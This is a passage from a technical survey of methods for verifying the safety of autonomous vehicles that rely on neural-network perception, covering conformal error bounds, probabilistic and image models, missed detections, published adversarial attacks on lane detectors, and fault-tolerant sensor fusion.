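Engineers can avoid the sum over time steps by scoring each run by its largest perception error. The conformal rule then gives a bound that, with probability 1 − α, holds for every reading in a new run. The runs must be independent, but the errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. For example, the bound still holds if worn paint causes network errors for a whole minute, provided such roads are as common in the calibration runs as in use.

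Together with the substitution proof, this gives a lower bound on the probability of safety. For example, if all readings conform in at least 95% of runs and the reachable set contains no unsafe state, a run is safe with probability at least 95%.

One disadvantage is that each run supplies only one score, however many images it contains. A guarantee of 95% requires at least 19 runs, and a guarantee that at most one run in a million fails to conform requires at least 999,999. The calibration runs are also specific to one controller and one distribution of starting states, so engineers who change the controller have to record new runs.

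### Error bounds that vary with the state

A single error bound for the whole run has to be large enough for the states where perception is worst. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, published by Geng, Waite and colleagues in December 2025, divides the states into regions and gives each region its own bound. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, introduced the idea in February 2025.

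The lane example x′ = x − 0.5z + d shows the benefit. With an error of up to 0.3 m everywhere, the long-run bound was 0.5 m. Now suppose the error is at most 0.1 m within 0.6 m of the centre, and up to 0.3 m only farther out. As before, a car that starts at 0.8 m is within 0.65 m after one step and 0.575 m after two. From then on the smaller error applies, so the bound falls to 0.4375 m at the next step and then approaches 0.3 m.

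To find the bounds, Geng and colleagues record many runs and note the largest error of each run while it is inside a given region. The conformal rule turns these maxima into a bound η_i for region i, with a permitted failure probability α_i. The sensor model is then

M(x) = all readings within η_i of the true value, for x in region i

If the α_i add up to α, the whole run conforms with probability at least 1 − α by the union bound. The sum is over regions instead of time steps, and there are usually far fewer regions. Splitting an overall α of 5% equally over 90 time steps would allow 0.056% for each, and a finite bound would require at least 1,799 calibration runs. Splitting it over seven regions allows 0.71% for each, and 139 runs are enough.

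Geng and colleagues choose the boundaries between regions with a genetic algorithm. It keeps the best half of the candidate divisions, recombines them and changes some at random. It prioritises small bounds in regions that the vehicle visits often, and gives more weight to early steps because errors in a reachability computation accumulate. It can distribute the α_i unequally, giving a region with large errors a bigger share of the permitted failures, which tightens its bound. Geng and colleagues use separate runs to choose the regions and calculate the bounds, which avoids the flaw in DaRePC's fitting step.

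The regions make the reachability computation branch. When the number of branches exceeds a limit, Geng and colleagues group them by the distance between their midpoints and replace each group with one set, centred on the group's average and wide enough to contain every member. They also delete any branch that lies entirely inside another.

The method was tested on two simulated vehicles and compared with an established form of conformal prediction whose error bound varies with time instead of state. Both methods' bounds were meant to hold in 95% of runs.

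The first vehicle was the car in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must swing back and forth in a valley to get over a hill. A network estimated the car's position from greyscale images of 400 by 600 pixels. The researchers blurred the images, which made the errors much larger at some positions than at others. The second vehicle was a one-tenth-scale racing car that took a corner using 21 laser distance measurements. A network and a filter turned these measurements into estimates of the car's heading and distance relative to a reference path. The errors in these estimates were concentrated near the corner.

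For each method, the table gives the version with the smallest reachable sets, summed over all time steps.

| | Bounds by state | Bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain Car: test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
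| Racing car: guaranteed distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: test runs within the error bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the state-dependent bounds made the reachable sets about a fifth smaller but took five times as long. With only two regions, the reachable sets were more than twice as large as with seven, and larger than those of every time-based version.

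Geng and colleagues write that their reachable sets are significantly smaller in both studies. The racing car results do not support this, since the areas differ by only about half a percent and several state-dependent versions had a larger area than the best time-based one. The clearer gains are about one more centimetre of guaranteed distance from the walls and higher coverage. Coverage exceeds the 95% target, probably because the union bound over the regions is pessimistic, so tighter bounds may be possible.

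Coverage for some Mountain Car versions was 94.7% on the 2,000 test runs, slightly below the target. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is an average over possible calibration samples, and the test figure also has random error. The blurred images are a limited test of robustness because, although the network had not seen blur in training, the calibration and test runs had the same kind of blur. The study therefore does not show what happens if the images change after calibration.

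The racing car example also shows that merging branches can weaken the guarantee. The car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the computation branches whenever the reachable set includes both states where it steers left and states where it steers right. With at most 25 branches per step, the analysis took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of 9 cm from the walls. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 cm. Allowing 500 took 336 hours and reduced the total area by another 6%, but did not increase the guaranteed distance, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, when the computation still has fewer than 50 branches.

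## Comparison with probabilistic models and models of the camera image

When a proof with a set-valued sensor model fails, the analyst does not learn how likely the vehicle is to reach an unsafe state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection to perception contracts. A contract ensures safety as long as the network meets it, but does not quantify the risk when the network violates it. This objection matters in practice because some readings fell outside their sets in most of the studies described so far.

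A model with probabilities can supply the missing figure, but it needs assumptions that a set does not.

### One error bound, very different risks

The lane example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Without the crosswind, the car's offset follows

x′ = x − 0.5z = 0.5x − 0.5v

where the error v is at most 0.3 m in either direction. In the worst case, the long-run bound b satisfies b = 0.5b + 0.15, which gives 0.30 m.

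Now suppose that the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3 m. Each error then has a variance of 0.3²/3 = 0.03, and the long-run variance s² of the offset satisfies

s² = 0.25·s² + 0.25·0.03

so s² = 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.10 m. The worst case is three standard deviations from the centre, and the car almost never gets near it.

If the error is instead a constant bias of −0.3 m, a car that starts in the centre moves to 0.15 m, then 0.225 m, then 0.2625 m. After ten steps, or one second at ten images a second, it is within a millimetre of the worst case, 0.30 m.

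Suppose the requirement is to stay within 28 cm of the centre. The set-valued model cannot prove this. If the errors at different steps are independent, the long-run chance of being outside the limit at a given step is about 1 in 540,000, which many engineers would accept. If each road instead has its own constant error, drawn from the same uniform distribution, the car settles at a distance from the centre equal to the size of that error, which is more than 28 cm on one road in fifteen.

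Over many roads, single readings have the same distribution in both cases, so testing readings one at a time cannot distinguish the cases. Partly correlated errors are nearly as bad as a constant error. If errors k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^k, the standard deviation of the offset is 0.16 m, compared with 0.17 m for a constant error.

The set-valued model is too pessimistic when errors change faster than the vehicle responds and the engineers have evidence of this, as they might for electronic noise in the camera. Assuming that errors are independent is too optimistic when their cause outlasts the vehicle's response. This car responds within a few tenths of a second, and worn paint, a low sun and a badly mounted camera all last longer than that.

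### Markov chains from confusion matrices

*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates failure probabilities for an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The system's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The paper divides distances of up to 8 m on either side into five classes and heading errors of up to 35 degrees into three.

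They then run the network on 11,108 images with known true values and count how often it reports each class. The result is a confusion matrix, which many developers compute anyway to evaluate their networks. For the heading, it looks like this:

| True heading error | Read as straight | Read as negative | Read as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (within about 11.7°) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
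| Negative (beyond −11.7°) | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Positive (beyond 11.7°) | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Each row gives a probability α(x, z) for every reading z in state x, where the set-valued model would give M(x). The probability that the aircraft moves from state x to state x′ is then

P(x, x′) = sum of α(x, z) over all readings z with f(x, g(z)) = x′

The model is a Markov chain, so the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. The tool PRISM analyses the chain and calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees. The size of the chain depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the network or the images, so the method works just as well for a network with billions of parameters. The method also needs no description of the camera.

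Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are drawn independently from the distribution the aircraft will encounter in use, and that this distribution does not change. They call relaxing these assumptions a challenging but important task. The chain also draws each reading independently of the previous one. If an aircraft has a positive heading error for five images in a row, the chain gives a probability of 0.377⁵, or 0.8%, that the network reads all five as straight. If all the misreadings came from a low sun that stays in view, the true probability would be close to 37.7%.

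Small samples are another problem. The network never confused a negative heading error with a positive one in 2,101 images, so the chain assigns this mistake zero probability. With 95% confidence, the data show only that it happens in less than about 0.14% of such images. The analysts therefore also explore confidence intervals for the probabilities. They use separate matrices for distance and heading to keep the chain small, so the model omits any tendency for both estimates to be wrong on the same image.

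The independence assumption also affects an extra safeguard in the study, which uses rules derived from the network's internal values to flag images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of images pass. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops or switches to a safe mode after a set number of failures. In the chain, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.179³, or 0.6%. An image taken a moment later shows much the same glare, so real failures probably come in longer runs.

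### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson and colleagues split the Boeing images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The errors on dark images also tended to go in one direction. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network gave the correct reading for 499 dark images but reported a negative heading error for 621, compared with 964 and 44 for bright images. Darkness therefore acts much like the constant bias in the lane example.

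They built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition and defined a scenario as 20 steps in one condition. For comparison, they built a pooled model that randomly draws a lighting condition at every step, in the same proportions as in the dataset. The table gives the highest probability of an error within two scenarios, given at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts in the stated position.

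| Lighting | Start on the centre line, pointing straight | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Redrawn at every step | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The pooled model gives a risk of 31% for an aircraft whose risk is 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. TaxiNet's heading accuracy over the whole dataset is 70%, which implies that about 57% of the images are dark. If that share of aircraft taxied entirely in the dark and the rest entirely in bright light, the average risk would be at most about 33%. The pooled figure is close to that, so it might be accurate enough for a fleet with that mix of lighting, but it would badly understate the risk for anyone deciding whether to allow taxiing after sunset.

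The separate chains are also quick to combine. For each scenario, the analysts compute a summary that lists the probability of an error and of each possible final state from every starting state. They can then multiply these summaries in any order. Computing all the summaries for the aircraft took 80 seconds.

Nobody knows in advance how the light will change, so Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for unknown sequences. They look for a condition on the probabilities of the aircraft's states with two properties. Whenever the condition holds at the start of a scenario, the probability of an error during the scenario is at most ε. If no error occurs, the condition holds again at the end. For k scenarios in any order, the rule then gives

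probability of an error ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^k

The condition serves as an invariant, but it describes distributions over states instead of single states. The rule allows the lighting conditions to occur in any order, just as a set-valued model allows any reading in its set, while the readings within each scenario stay random. This division is sensible if an expert can list the relevant conditions and each lasts for a whole number of scenarios.

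The resulting bounds are weak for this aircraft. With ε = 0.306, the bound is already 84% after five scenarios. A second study of a simulated racing car that steers by laser measurements gave more varied results. On straight track, ε is zero, so in the model the car can drive any number of straight segments without an error. For any mixture of straights and right turns, ε is 0.13, and it rises to 0.74 when left turns are included. Watson and colleagues advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse, but a designer can still see from the comparison that left turns need work.

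### Ranges of probabilities

An analyst who has some data but does not trust exact probabilities can give each probability a range. The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process. A tool such as PRISM computes the maximum failure probability over all probabilities within the ranges and all choices at any open transitions.

Suppose every error in the lane example points either left or right. If each direction has a probability of exactly 0.5, the probability of ten left errors in a row is 0.1%. If the probability of a left error can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability of ten in a row can be as high as 0.6%. If it can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the probability of ten in a row can be as high as 100%, which matches the result from a set-valued model. Sets and exact probabilities are the two extremes of the same family, and the width of the ranges determines where a model lies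 between them.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* constructs such ranges for a car that should brake for a stationary obstacle. The reading has only two values, detected and not detected, and the car brakes only after a detection. The construction has three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Count the detections in each bin and calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability. Dividing the permitted error equally among the bins ensures that all the intervals hold together with the stated confidence.
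3. Widen each interval to allow for changes within the bin, because the data give only the bin's average. The amount comes from a smooth curve of detection probability against distance (a logistic regression), and equals the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in the bin.

Choosing a bin width involves a trade-off. Narrow bins contain few images, so their confidence intervals are wide, but the detection probability changes more within wide bins. In one test, the true probability was 62% at 30 m, 50% at 35 m and 38% at 40 m. A bin from 30 to 35 m therefore requires widening the confidence interval by about 12 percentage points on each side, and a bin from 30 to 40 m by about 24.

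The main test used the CARLA driving simulator and the YOLO11 object detector. The researchers recorded 181,000 images in 500 runs toward a parked car at a constant 6 metres per second. They then simulated 500 braking runs that began 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The approaching car failed to stop in time in 330 of them, so the true collision probability was between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

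The range from the full method contained the true safety probability at every bin width tested. Without the third step, it did so only for narrow bins. A model with exact probabilities, as in earlier work, missed the true value at every bin width. Small errors in the detection probabilities can evidently add up to a wrong result for the whole system. But the braking system tested fails two times in three, which makes it an easy case, and the test doesn't show whether the ranges would be narrow enough to certify a good system.

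The paper calls its models provably conservative, but the proof assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. The researchers report that the assumption largely held in their tests and leave its theoretical analysis to future work.

The ranges also do not account for lasting errors. Suppose a detector always recognises a silver car and never a black one, and half of all cars are black. Its average detection probability is 50%, and with enough data the range around that average is narrow. In the model, ten misses in a row then have a probability of about 0.1%, but they happen with every black car. The confidence intervals have a similar weakness. They are calculated as if all images in a bin were independent, although successive images from one run look much alike and every run showed the same parked car.

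### Testing the model in a new environment

Ranges of probabilities have another use, because engineers can check whether a new environment still falls inside them. Peper and colleagues built such a check into their method. They first compute ranges from data in the original environment and prove a lower bound on the probability of success. Engineers then collect readings with known true states in the new environment, and the check proceeds separately for each bin of states:

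1. Begin by treating every possible distribution of readings as equally plausible.
2. Update this belief with the new readings, using Bayes' rule.
3. Draw many distributions from the updated belief and count the share that lies within the original ranges.

That share is the confidence that the old model still describes the bin. The final result is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider ranges make it easier for a new environment to fit but lower the proven probability of success. Choosing the size of the sets in a perception contract involves the same trade-off.

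In a simulated test, a vehicle had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model guaranteed a success probability of at least 58%. In four new datasets from the original environment, the vehicle succeeded in every run, and the confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a constant bias of 2.45 to 3 units in the estimates, the success rate fell to between 3% and 51%, below the guarantee, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

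The check separated the two groups perfectly, but Peper and colleagues had left out biases between 0 and 2.45 because they could not clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model. An engineer would most need help with these unclear cases.

The guarantee is meant for the most conservative confidence figure, which is the lowest in any bin. In the experiments, that figure was too sensitive to bins with little data, so the reported confidence is the median over all bins. A median of 75% is compatible with a confidence of zero in almost half of the bins, possibly including those next to the barrier.

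The method has so far handled only small problems. For Mountain Car, with noisy images as input, the model has 1,008 bins and about 23,000 transitions. From two starting points, the car reaches the hilltop with a probability of at least 99.9%, but from one of them it starts at top speed, about four steps from the goal. The bounds also depend heavily on bin size. In the target-reaching task, the guaranteed success probability was 3.6% with bins one unit wide and 69.5% with bins 0.75 units wide.

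### Cameras as geometry

All these models discard the image. For simple scenes, an analyst can model the image itself, because geometry determines where objects appear in it. In a pinhole camera with a focal length of F pixels, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears F·X/Z pixels from the middle of the image. With F = 1,000, a runway light 20 m to the side and 500 m ahead appears 40 pixels from the middle. If the aircraft moves one metre sideways, the light shifts by two pixels.

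NNLander-VeriF (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses this kind of geometry for an aircraft that lands by camera. It models the camera as extra layers in front of the control network. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input instead of an image, so existing verification tools can analyse it. The resulting proof covers every position in a region and requires no image data.

A model of the camera image applies only to a scene made up of what the analyst has drawn, such as the edges of a runway. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* notes that such models are difficult to extend to visually complex scenes. Glare on wet tarmac, for example, has no simple formula.

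Interval images, described in a 2024 paper by Habeeb and colleagues, can represent richer scenes if the analyst has a complete three-dimensional model. An interval image covers a small region of camera positions and gives each pixel a range that includes its values in all images taken from that region. A verification tool then bounds the network's output over these ranges. The ranges treat pixels as independent, so they also include images that no camera position produces, such as one showing the same lane marking in two places. Using smaller regions reduces the number of these impossible images but requires more analyses. Păsăreanu and colleagues also criticize an earlier method for known three-dimensional scenes because it captures only one environment and one camera.

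### Generated images and learned noise

A generative network can learn the appearance of a scene from examples. In 2021 Katz and colleagues trained one on simulated images from a taxiing aircraft. The network produces an image from the aircraft's state and a few numbers that represent everything else that changes the picture. It can be joined to the control network to form a single network with few inputs, as the geometric camera can. The proof then covers exactly the images that the generator can produce.

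The computation needed to analyse the joined networks limits this approach. Watson and colleagues observe that neural network verification generally works only for networks of modest size. The emergency-braking study described earlier needed more than 1,000 GPU-hours with greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. TaxiNet's images are in colour and have 70 times as many pixels.

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) try to keep the learned part small by splitting the model in two. A base model produces the measurement under ideal conditions, and a separate network adds noise of adjustable strength. Engineers can then combine one base model with several kinds of noise.

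For Mountain Car, they used greyscale images of 20 by 30 pixels, and the networks that add blur or change the contrast have only 50 neurons in their hidden layer. They proved that the car gets up the hill for a range of starting positions and for every strength of blur and contrast in the chosen ranges. The blur proof alone required 2,057 separate analyses that took more than 17 hours each on average, or about four years of computation in total, which they spread over a server with 95 cores.

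Their second vehicle was a one-tenth-scale racing car with real laser measurements. Shiny surfaces deflect some of the laser beams, so the wall appears to have gaps. A smooth generator reproduces these jumps badly because it also produces all the values in between. Waite and colleagues therefore trained a classifier that determines which of the 21 beams disappear and sets their readings to the maximum range.

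The largest classifier got all 21 beams right in every recorded scan. The proof used a smaller one, which got all 21 right in 87% of scans. Classifiers of several sizes had been trained to find out how large a model the verification tool could handle. Only 115 runs were recorded, and all of them were used for training, so both accuracies were measured on training data.

They also simulated four controllers with the smaller noise model and compared the results with real runs. For three controllers, the share of safe runs was 2 to 8 percentage points higher in simulation than in reality. The fourth crashed in every real run but completed 29% of its simulated runs safely. The final proof covers a right turn from a narrow range of starting positions, with one of the better controllers and an added network that filters out the noise.

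An image model still has a conformance problem, because engineers have to show that it covers the real images. This is harder to check than for a set of readings, since a difference of a few pixels between two images may be harmless or disastrous. Waite and colleagues therefore feed both real and modelled images to the position estimator and compare its outputs, which are the readings that a set-valued model describes directly. An image model takes more work, but it lets engineers prove properties of the network's behaviour between the test samples. The network is part of that proof, so they have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network.

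The table lists what each kind of model requires and provides. The data for the set-valued model can be single readings or, for the conformal bounds described earlier, whole runs.

| Model | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-valued sensor model | Every reading lies in its set | No unsafe state, whatever the pattern of errors | Readings with known true states, to set or test the sets |
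| Markov chain from a confusion matrix | Fixed distribution; each reading depends only on the present state | A failure probability | Representative images for every class of state |
| Separate chain for each condition | The same within each condition; a complete list of conditions | A failure probability for a known sequence, or a bound for any sequence | Representative images for every class in every condition |
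| Interval Markov decision process | Each reading depends only on the present state; limited change within a bin | A range for the failure probability, with stated confidence | Many readings in every bin; new ones for each new environment |
| Geometric camera or interval images | The real scene and camera match the model | No unsafe state for any modelled image | Camera parameters and scene geometry |
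| Generative network | The generator can produce every relevant image | No unsafe state for any image it can produce | Many images with known states, often simulated |
| Base model with learned noise | Base and noise together cover the real measurements | No unsafe state within the modelled range of noise | A base model, and noisy measurements with known states |

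## Missed objects, attacks and unfamiliar conditions

Most of the perception errors described so far have a measurable size. If a network misjudges an offset by 20 cm, a large enough set still contains the reading. But an object detector can also miss a pedestrian entirely, and that error can't be measured in centimetres.

### A pedestrian who disappears from the readings

Let x be the distance to a pedestrian ahead. The detector either estimates this distance or reports that nothing is there. A model that allows both is

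M(x) = [x − r, x + r] ∪ {nothing}

where ∪ joins the two sets. In one run of this model, the sensor returns "nothing" in every image until the car hits the pedestrian. Reducing r makes no difference. A different controller doesn't help either, because these readings are the same as on an empty road, and a car that stopped for them would never drive anywhere. If the analyst removes "nothing" from the set, the proof can succeed, but the first missed detection violates conformance.

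The Markov chains described earlier can give each miss a probability, but a proof needs a limit on the misses, and the model needs a memory to express one. The analyst adds a counter m to the state, which records how many images in a row have missed the pedestrian. With a limit of three, the model becomes

M(x, m) = [x − r, x + r] ∪ {nothing} if m is less than 3

M(x, m) = [x − r, x + r] if m = 3

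A detection resets the counter to zero. At 10 m/s and ten images per second, the car travels 1 m per image, so it covers 3 m during three misses. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 10 m to stop. The limit therefore has to hold from at least 13 m away, plus an allowance for the distance error r and the response time of the brakes.

The stopping distance also depends on the controller. Suppose the car releases its brakes whenever the pedestrian disappears from the readings. The model allows three misses, one detection, three more misses and so on. In that case, the car brakes for only one image in four and travels more than 41 m before it stops. A controller that keeps braking for at least three images after each detection avoids this problem. Alternatively, the analyst can limit the total number of misses during an approach, whether or not they are consecutive.

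### Evidence for a limit on misses

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated how many misses an automated car can tolerate as it approaches a stopped car. The car's detector, PointPillars, processes ten laser scans a second and sends the results to a tracker, which remembers objects and predicts their movement. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, the car then accelerates toward the obstacle, and a 0.48-second gap in braking, or five scans, is enough to cause a crash. They therefore conclude that a crash requires at least 14 misses. They don't require the misses to be consecutive, because some separated misses are also dangerous.

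The nine extra misses help only if the tracker is already tracking the stopped car. By the same braking figures, a car at the speed limit of 40 km/h must start gentle braking 34.7 m from the obstacle, and even emergency braking fails if it starts less than 21.6 m away. The car covers the distance between these two points in 12 scans. If the detector has not yet found the obstacle at 34.7 m, 12 more misses are enough to cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adopts the limits of nine and five misses for a different detector, so the same condition applies there.

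To estimate how often 14 misses occur, Salay and colleagues tested the detector on single scans. In ordinary scenes it missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 scans, which gave an upper bound of 6.7% after allowing for sampling error. An approach lasts at most 55 scans, so if misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more is at most about 1 in 87,000. For crowded scenes they had only 67 scans, and the bound on that probability was about 1 in 490. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the overall bound is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of it because the sample was so small, even though their measured miss rate was slightly lower.

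The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness, as the earlier example of a detector that never recognises black cars shows. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual cars. If the detector never recognises one car in 1,000, the probability of 14 misses is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound. But these cars would raise the miss rate over single scans by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in a sample of 1,479.

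Engineers therefore need recordings of whole approaches. They can score each approach by its longest series of misses and apply the conformal rule described earlier. If none of 999 independent approaches has a series longer than three misses, a new approach from the same distribution stays within that limit with probability at least 99.9%. But the approaches have to involve different pedestrians, because a thousand drives toward the same test dummy provide little evidence about a person in a wheelchair or under an umbrella.

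### Attackers who stay inside the set

A set-valued model handles some deliberate attacks without any change. In the lane example x′ = x − 0.5z + d, the car stays within 0.8 m of the centre if every reading is within 0.6 m of the truth. This holds even if an attacker knows the car's position, its controller and the coming gusts of wind, and chooses each false reading accordingly, as long as the readings stay in the set. The 0.6 m limit covers the network's own errors as well as the attacker's, so if the network's errors reach 0.25 m, the proof allows the attacker to add at most 0.35 m.

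Engineers then have to show that the attacker's influence is limited. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a limit on how much an attacker can change the image. It calculates the range of outputs the network can produce for all images within that limit. This range gives an error bound, which is used to compute the vehicle's reachable set.

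They tested the two steps separately. For the network, they used a small classifier whose output is near 1 for odd handwritten digits and near 0 for even ones. Over 100 images, the calculated error bound averaged about 0.1 in each direction and reached 0.29 in the worst case. The method assumes that the network makes no errors on unaltered images, and it bounds the error only for images close to a given one. Bounding the error for all images is much harder, and existing methods can do it only for small, simple networks.

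### Attackers who leave the set

People who tamper with a road have no reason to limit themselves to small changes in pixel values. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) introduced an attack on automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function in many new cars. The attack uses a specially designed patch on the road surface. According to *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022), the design accounts for changes in the car's position and heading as the attack takes effect, so the patch continues to mislead the network in later images.

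If an attacker shifts every reading in the lane example by one metre in the same direction, a car that starts in the centre has a wheel over the lane marking after three steps, even without wind. The error is outside the set, so the safety proof doesn't apply.

*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies how attacks affect the whole car, not just the network's output. It connects four types of lane-detection network to the steering software of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and simulates the car's path. An attack succeeds if it moves the car more than 0.735 m sideways, enough to take it from the middle of a 3.6 m lane to the line. The simulations show a gap between the results of the usual tests on images and the effect on driving.

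*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) described an attack that uses patterns of sunlight and shadow on the road, which the network detects as lane markings, and needs no paint or patch. In simulation, the attack made the car violate the safety requirement in up to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. It also made a real car with a commercially available driver-assistance device leave its lane.

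A high coverage figure does not protect against such attacks, because it applies only when the environment e is drawn from a stated distribution, and an attacker chooses e. Suppose engineers test a million independent ordinary images and every reading lies in its set. They can then say with 95% confidence that at most about three in a million ordinary images would give a reading outside its set. But the attacker needs only one pattern that works, and that pattern may never occur on an ordinary road.

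Engineers can add attacked images to the test, but the result applies only to attacks like those they included. A test with patches and false road markings, for example, would not have covered the shadows. To cover every attack of a certain kind, they have to establish conformance for every environment the attacker can create, which random sampling cannot do.

### Combining several sensors

Engineers can assume a limit on how many sensors are wrong instead of on how wrong each one can be. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) proposed a method for combining several sensors that measure the same quantity. Each sensor returns an interval of possible true values and is correct if that interval contains the true value. At most f of the n sensors may be faulty at a time. The fused interval runs from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f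 of the intervals.

Suppose three sensors measure a car's speed in metres per second and return

[10, 14], [12, 16] and [20, 22]

If at most one sensor is faulty, the true speed lies in at least two of the intervals. Only speeds from 12 to 14 do, so the fused interval is [12, 14]. The method also identifies the faulty sensor here, because its interval, [20, 22], does not overlap the fused interval and so cannot contain the true speed.

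The fused interval always contains the true value if no more than f sensors are faulty, whatever the faulty ones return. But it may also contain impossible values. With f = 1 and the intervals [10, 12], [11, 20] and [19, 22], either the first or third sensor must be wrong, but nobody can tell which, so the true speed is either between 11 and 12 or between 19 and 20. Marzullo's method returns [11, 20], including the gap, so that the control program always receives a single interval.

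A faulty sensor can also make the result less precise. If the third sensor in the original example returns [0, 100], every speed from 10 to 16 lies in at least two intervals. The fused interval [10, 16] is wider than that of either correct sensor. A fourth, correct sensor that returns [11, 15] solves this problem, since a speed now has to lie in three intervals, and the result is [11, 15]. In general, the width depends on the assumed number of faults:

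| Assumed number of faulty sensors f | Greatest possible width of the fused interval |
|---|---|
| Less than n/3 | The width of some correct sensor's interval |
| At least n/3 but less than n/2 | The width of some sensor's interval, possibly a faulty one |
| n/2 or more | Unlimited |

Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the method to attacks. In their system, the sensors send their intervals one after another over a shared line, so a compromised sensor that transmits late can read the others' intervals before sending its own. The attacker wants to widen the fused interval to include unsafe values without being detected.

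In the speed example, an attacker who has seen [10, 14] and [12, 16] could send [14, 18]. This extends the fused interval from [12, 14] to [12, 16]. The check for faulty sensors does not flag the attacker's interval because it overlaps the fused interval. If speeds above 15 are unsafe, the car must treat its speed as potentially unsafe, although the true speed is at most 14.

Ivanov and colleagues recommend that the most precise sensors transmit first, because an attacker who controls a sensor that transmits early knows less about the other intervals. In the worst case, an attacker does the most damage with precise sensors and gains nothing from the least precise ones. Ivanov and colleagues also use earlier measurements to narrow the result. If the speed was between 12 and 13 a moment ago and can change by at most 1 between measurements, it must now be between 11 and 14, which reduces [12,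 16] to [12, 14] again. They prove that using past measurements in their way never makes the result less precise, and they tested the method on a ground robot.

In later work, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) try to distinguish attacks from brief ordinary faults, in *Security of cyber-physical systems in the presence of transient sensor faults*. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) compares groups of sensors to find measurements that agree, without needing the sensors' error bounds, but it still requires that attackers control fewer than half of the sensors. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) reports simulations with ten sensors in which Marzullo's algorithm performed well as long as at most a third of the sensors were faulty.

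### Networks that fail together

All these guarantees depend on the limit f, and engineers can justify a small f only if the sensors rarely fail at the same time. Marzullo therefore asks for sensors that "fail independently". Three neural networks that process images from the same camera are unlikely to fail independently, especially if they were trained on similar data.

Suppose the true speed is 13 and a common weakness misleads two of three networks. Those two return [20, 22] and [21, 23], while the third correctly returns [10, 14]. If at most one fault is assumed, the fused interval is [21, 22]. It doesn't contain the true speed, and the check identifies the only correct network as faulty.

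Correlated errors can greatly increase the failure rate. If each of three networks is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong about 0.03% of the time. If all three always fail together, the figure is 1%, more than 30 times as high. Attackers can look for such shared weaknesses. The shadow study optimised its patterns against three different lane-detection networks. It shows that different network designs are no reason to assume independent errors, though it doesn't show that one pattern misleads all three at once.

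A fault limit is easier to justify when the sensors work on different physical principles. For example, a patch of sunlight may cause errors in a camera without affecting a laser scanner. But heavy snow can interfere with both, so engineers still need evidence about how often the sensors fail together.

### Conditions the data did not include

Snow can also invalidate a coverage figure without any attacker. Suppose engineers measured 99% coverage on dry and wet roads, but 5% of the images the network receives in use show snow. If nothing is known about the network's performance in snow, the overall coverage could be as low as 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. During a snowstorm, every image shows snow, so the measurement supports no claim about coverage.

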